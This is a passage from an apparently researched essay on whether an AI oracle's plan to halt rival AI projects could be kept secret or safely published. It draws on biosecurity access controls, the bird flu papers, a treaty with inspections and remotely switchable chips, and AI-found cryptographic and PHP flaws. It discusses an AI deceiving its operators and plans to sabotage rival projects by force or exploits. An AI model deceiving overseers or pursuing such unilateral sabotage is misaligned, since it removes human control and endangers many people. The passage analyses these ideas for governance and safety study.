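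However, somebody has to fit the parts together. If three coordinators know the whole plan, there is about a 3% chance that one of them leaks it, so its secrecy depends almost entirely on those three people. If the teams share a computer network, a single break-in could also expose all five parts.

The chance that at least one part leaks is still 39%, and one part might be enough to do harm, as Stuxnet's method of getting into computers was. A rival with a capable AI might also be able to work out the missing parts. And if each reviewer sees only one part, nobody may notice a danger that appears when the parts are combined.

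Cryptography can divide a stored file more safely. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into, say, five pieces, so that any three are enough to rebuild it but any two reveal nothing about it. The owners could use this to keep the plan locked until three of the five people holding pieces agreed to open it. Once they had rebuilt the file, though, anyone who could read it could copy it.

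### Giving access to vetted people

Some checks need experts who can read the details. Managed access gives hazardous information only to vetted people, under conditions. Biologists recently used it for a study of DNA screening.

Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are ordering something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed thousands of the new versions. The researchers and their partners developed and deployed better software before the paper came out.

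The researchers still had to decide what to do with their data and methods, which could help other scientists improve the screening further but might also help someone evade it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some of the advisers they consulted wanted full transparency so that people could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. The researchers settled on tiered access, which they set up with a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Scientists apply to the nonprofit, which considers who they are and what they want the material for.

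This is a reasonable model for reviewing a pivotal plan, but the DNA researchers had an easier problem. They had already deployed a fix, so a leak would probably do less harm than it would have a few months earlier. The owners of a pivotal plan couldn't deploy a fix first without ruining the plan.

Vetting can establish a person's identity, record and stated purpose, but people can lie about their purpose or change their minds later. Williams had worked for an intelligence agency, so he would probably have looked like an excellent candidate. Access controls can fail too, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview.

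The owners could make reviewers read the plan in a guarded room and leave with no notes or devices. This would protect long DNA sequences and computer code fairly well, because hardly anyone could memorise them. It would do much less to protect the main idea.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to restrict hazardous research at the last moment ended with full publication. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

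That December, the board that advises the US government on hazardous biology recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding, and the journals said their decision would depend partly on whether the government created a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

No such system was ready, and in February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that there was no practical way to set one up quickly. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Both teams revised their papers, and Fouchier clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had feared. In March the advisory board reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the main part of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in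 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

By the time the board made its first recommendation, Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and editors and reviewers had read the manuscripts. Newspapers around the world then covered the dispute. Cutting the details might still have made the work harder to copy, but it could no longer hide that bird flu could spread this way between mammals.

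There is no public record of anyone using either paper to cause harm. The board's original fears may have been exaggerated, or few people may have had both the skill and the wish to misuse the research. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about whether suppression was necessary, though it is better evidence of how hard suppression is to arrange late. The DNA researchers had their access system ready when their paper came out. The owners of a pivotal plan would need theirs before they asked the oracle, because the first people to read its answer would already hold the plan.

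## Could a plan stop rivals and still be safe to publish?

If the plan were harmless in anyone's hands, the owners could post it online and would not need guarded rooms or vetted reviewers. So before asking for a dangerous plan, they would want to know whether a safer one could stop rivals who refuse to stop, without giving a thief anything useful. The evidence comes mostly from thought experiments and from analogies with software flaws and arms control.

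### Why power and danger might come together

Rivals who do not want to stop will resist, so the plan has to include a way to overcome well-funded people who are trying to protect themselves. That method would probably also work against a hospital or a small country, unless it depended on surprise, in which case publishing it would make it ineffective.

A well-intentioned plan can still be dangerous to publish. One defender of pivotal acts compares them to releasing a harmless virus that makes everybody immune to other viruses, without waiting for governments to approve it. Someone who stole the design of that virus would learn how to make something that spreads to everyone on Earth, and might find a way to make it harmful.

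The argument assumes that the plan itself must supply the force that overcomes resistance. The argument could fail if the plan changed what rivals wanted, made their AI less dangerous, or relied on power that somebody already had. Each of the main alternatives to a pivotal act takes at least one of these approaches.

### What Yudkowsky's claim covers

Yudkowsky makes a claim that sounds similar in his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that no pivotal output of an AGI is both "humanly checkable" and safe to use for saving the world once people have checked it.

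He was thinking of an AI that might be trying to deceive its operators. A pivotal act has to use something the AI has worked out and people have not, so people can't predict everything the plan will do from what they already know. If they could, he argues, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that field.

Yudkowsky argued here that human checking can't be what makes a pivotal output safe. He did not say that every such output is unsafe, and he was not writing about leaks. An honest oracle would remove much of the problem he had in mind, because its owners could ask about side effects and believe the answers. But his reasoning still counts against publishing a plan, because owners who can't predict what the plan will do when they follow it themselves would find it even harder to predict what millions of strangers could do with it.

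People can sometimes check things they would have struggled to invent. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took about a week to find a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. A plan for stopping every AI project would be much harder to check, because it would depend on how people and governments reacted.

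### A theorem that saves the world

Yudkowsky imagined an output that was pivotal and harmless to leak. In his 2021 debate with Ngo, he supposed that aliens would give people a safe superintelligence as soon as they received a computer-checkable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. People could then try to build a fairly shallow AI that found the proof by memorising huge numbers of patterns. He thought this was plausible, though he wasn't sure it would work. He said that if a real pivotal act needed only an AI that proved theorems, pursuing it would immediately take priority over all other research.

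A thief could do no harm with the proof, and might even deliver it to the aliens sooner. But the proof saves the world only because the aliens have promised to do the difficult work in return for it. Nobody knows of a real theorem whose proof would bring similar help.

AI has become far better at proving theorems since 2021. The proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and VP ≠ VNP settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, but they didn't force any AI project to stop.

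### Faster alignment research

Ngo hoped that faster alignment research could be the pivotal act. He thought AI systems trained mainly to make predictions might lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals, and so could become very good at solving intellectual problems without trying to change the world.

Yudkowsky replied that every AI output has effects in the world, whatever its makers call the task. He considered alignment research especially dangerous work for an AI, so he thought anyone with an AI safe enough to do it should first use that AI for an easier pivotal act. When Shah later summarised Ngo's idea, Yudkowsky said that asking for systems weak enough to be safe but able to do world-saving work was like asking for water that isn't wet.

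Most of this reply is about whether the AI is safe to run, and an honest oracle might be safe to run. If so, alignment research would be among the safest things to ask it for, because a leak would help other developers avoid losing control of their AI. Ngo's idea would work best if the remaining developers were taking risks only because they didn't know how to avoid them.

Publishing the research would do little to stop developers who ignored it because following it took time or money. It could also help people with bad aims, since a dictator with a copy would get more obedient machines.

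Alignment research can also speed up the race. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, whose success drew many more companies and much more money into AI. Better alignment methods from an oracle could have a similar effect by making powerful AI more useful and reassuring developers who would otherwise hold back.

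### Many parties instead of one

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that the world may need a large change of direction, but he thinks a single organisation planning to force it would create fear and conflict. He prefers a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change.

Critch's example is an "immune system" against dangerous AI. The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would send out electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. If one organisation imposed this on everybody, it would be a pivotal act. If different countries and companies designed, built and installed the parts, it would be a pivotal process. Critch thinks the process is safer because the world changes a piece at a time, and more practical because it causes less alarm. He grants that it requires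 a lot of coordination and does not predict that people will manage it.

Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He suspected the proposal sounded gentler than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer. Another critic worried that every extra step and participant would slow a careful project while less careful ones went ahead.

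Thousands of people in several countries would have to read a plan for a pivotal process, so it could hardly stay secret and would have to be fairly safe to publish from the start. Instructions for securing the internet might be safe enough, but a device that can disable a rogue AI's computers can also disable a hospital's. Once countries had installed the devices, a thief would probably want control of them more than a copy of the plan. Dividing control among many countries would limit what one thief could do, but would also make it harder to shut down an AI that was spreading quickly.

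### A halt with inspections

A treaty could stop AI development without any new weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026, proposes a halt led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

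They think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that governments do not yet want to.

The text of such a treaty is already public, so a thief would gain nothing from it. The danger is that what inspectors see could leak, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the proposal's risks.

The longer version of the paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes a full draft treaty with several safeguards against leaks. Developers would have to disclose all their code and data before a monitored training run, but the treaty's technical staff could examine the data only under supervision, with a log of who saw what. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have more automatic monitoring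 and fewer foreign visitors. Inspectors investigating a suspected violation would pass on only what was relevant to the treaty.

But the technical staff would have to give the United States and China everything they received or produced, unfiltered. The draft also tells countries to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries in banned areas of research. Those reports would go to the same staff, so if someone stumbled on a shortcut to superintelligence and reported it, both governments would learn of it. The staff would have to share everything because neither government would trust the other without doing its own analysis. That is probably realistic, but it means the safeguards are weakest at keeping secrets from the two countries best able to use them.

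Governments have misused inspections before. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi military. The draft treaty cites those inspections as a precedent.

Searching inspectors on the way out would not stop them from remembering an idea, and some of the most valuable AI techniques are simple enough to explain in a conversation. A leaked technique could weaken the treaty, because the treaty limits the number of operations, and better techniques achieve more with each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about seven. If a similar advance leaked, a secret project might need only a seventh as many chips, which would be easier to hide. Inspectors could stop anyone from using it in declared training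 runs, where the treaty allows only approved techniques.

The treaty would also need a way to deal with countries that refused to stop. As a last resort, it would let members sabotage AI projects, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force. Members could announce this because most of the force already exists, and publishing the treaty would not weaken it. But the threat works only if the members are much stronger than the country that refuses, and even then it could start a war.

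Sabotage might still require secret files. Criminals reused part of Stuxnet, one of the draft's precedents, within weeks of its discovery. A public treaty could therefore depend on exploits that would be as dangerous if they got out as a pivotal plan that used the same kind of sabotage.

The draft also allows for chips that the treaty's governing council, at first the United States and China, could switch off remotely. An oracle might help design them, and both governments would want to examine the design before trusting it. Publishing the design need not be dangerous. Designers of encryption routinely publish their methods and keep only the keys secret. A thief who got the chips' keys could threaten to shut down data centres, but the council could replace stolen keys, whereas it could not make a leaked idea secret again.

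### Defences that people can publish

An oracle could also help people protect themselves by finding flaws in software or designing better vaccines. These defenses would leave rival projects running but might make it harder for their AI to do serious damage.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. They expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to be cheap to attack with and practically impossible to defend against. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers might strike before the defences are ready. Two events in 2026 give some idea of how attackers and defenders might fare in software.

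HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which people use to prove that a message or file is genuine. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

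Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, with code to demonstrate it. This was safe because nobody was relying on HAWK. Leiden University, whose researchers worked on HAWK, describes it as experimental in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

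Publication also made the attack nearly useless to thieves. A thief who stole it in June could have kept quiet, hoped that the United States would adopt HAWK, and then forged signatures for years. After July, there was little chance that anyone would adopt HAWK in that form.

The attack depends on a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, so it is a mathematical discovery, like the proof in Yudkowsky's example. It would have been dangerous to publish if banks had already been using HAWK. Whether a theorem is safe to leak depends on what people have built on the assumption that it is false, or that nobody will find it.

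Anthropic asked what researchers should do if an AI found a practical attack on encryption already in use. The companies whose findings led to the US government's encryption warning in December kept the details private.

The second event involved PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* says word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

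The fixes could also help attackers, because PHP's code is public and anyone could compare the new version with the old one to see where the holes had been. A capable AI can make that comparison quickly. The developers couldn't get the fixes to millions of website owners without also revealing them to attackers.

In the first few days, up to 26 October, attackers broke into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody reported the mass attacks that people had feared, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Restricting access to sites and installing the fixes quickly may have helped. Some attackers may also have broken in quietly, as spies usually try to.

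Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to try to give defenders a head start. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox show how much the model can help them. But by early November, software maintainers were known to have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That figure may not include flaws that companies in the programme found and fixed in their own products, and maintainers had not had long to act on the most recent reports.

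The head start may not last much longer. If Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity applies to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by about November, when most of the reported flaws still had no known fix.

Even if the programme had gone perfectly, it would not have stopped a rival AI project. Better security would protect careless developers as well as hospitals, making an exploit against those developers less likely to work. Owners who hoped to stop rivals with an exploit would have to leave the flaw unfixed everywhere, including in their own country's hospitals.

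### Comparing the plans

The table compares these alternatives with the two kinds of plan that work by force.

| Plan | Does it work on unwilling rivals? | Does it work once public? | What does a thief gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-melting machines | Yes | Yes, if there is no defence | A weapon that might destroy almost anything |
| Exploit against AI projects | Yes, until they fix the flaw | Only on computers without the fix | A way into other computers with the same flaw |
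| Proof for helpful aliens | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Alignment research | No | Yes | More obedient AI |
| Pivotal process | Only if the participants use force | Yes | Little from the plan, but a lot from control of the devices |
| Verified halt | Only if its members are strong enough | Yes | Secrets seen by inspectors, and perhaps the keys to switch off chips |
| Finding and fixing flaws | No | Yes, if people install the fixes | Attacks that work until they do |

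The entries for finding and fixing flaws are the best supported, because HAWK, PHP and Project Glasswing are real cases. The last two entries for exploits are also well supported, since EternalBlue kept working on unpatched computers and was useful to many kinds of thief. There is less evidence that an exploit could permanently stop an unwilling rival. Stuxnet destroyed about a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

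The best evidence that a verified halt could work is an analogy with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is public and has 191 parties, and most countries have never built a bomb. But North Korea joined the treaty, left it and built one. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a halt believe, even one such failure could be disastrous.

Developers already publish alignment research, and others are free to ignore it, so the first two entries in that row are fairly well supported. ChatGPT shows that such research can make AI more useful, but any claim about what a thief would gain from an oracle's much better methods is a guess. The rows for GPU-melting machines and pivotal processes are entirely conjecture, and the helpful aliens are only a thought experiment.

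The aliens' proof is also the only plan in the table that works on unwilling rivals, still works after publication and is useless to a thief. A real plan with all three properties may still be possible, since people thought of every plan in the table and an oracle might find a better one. Before asking for anything more dangerous, the owners could ask the oracle for a plan that is safe to publish. Even a "no" might save them from searching for one, although a rival who heard that answer would learn that any plan the owners pursued was probably worth stealing.
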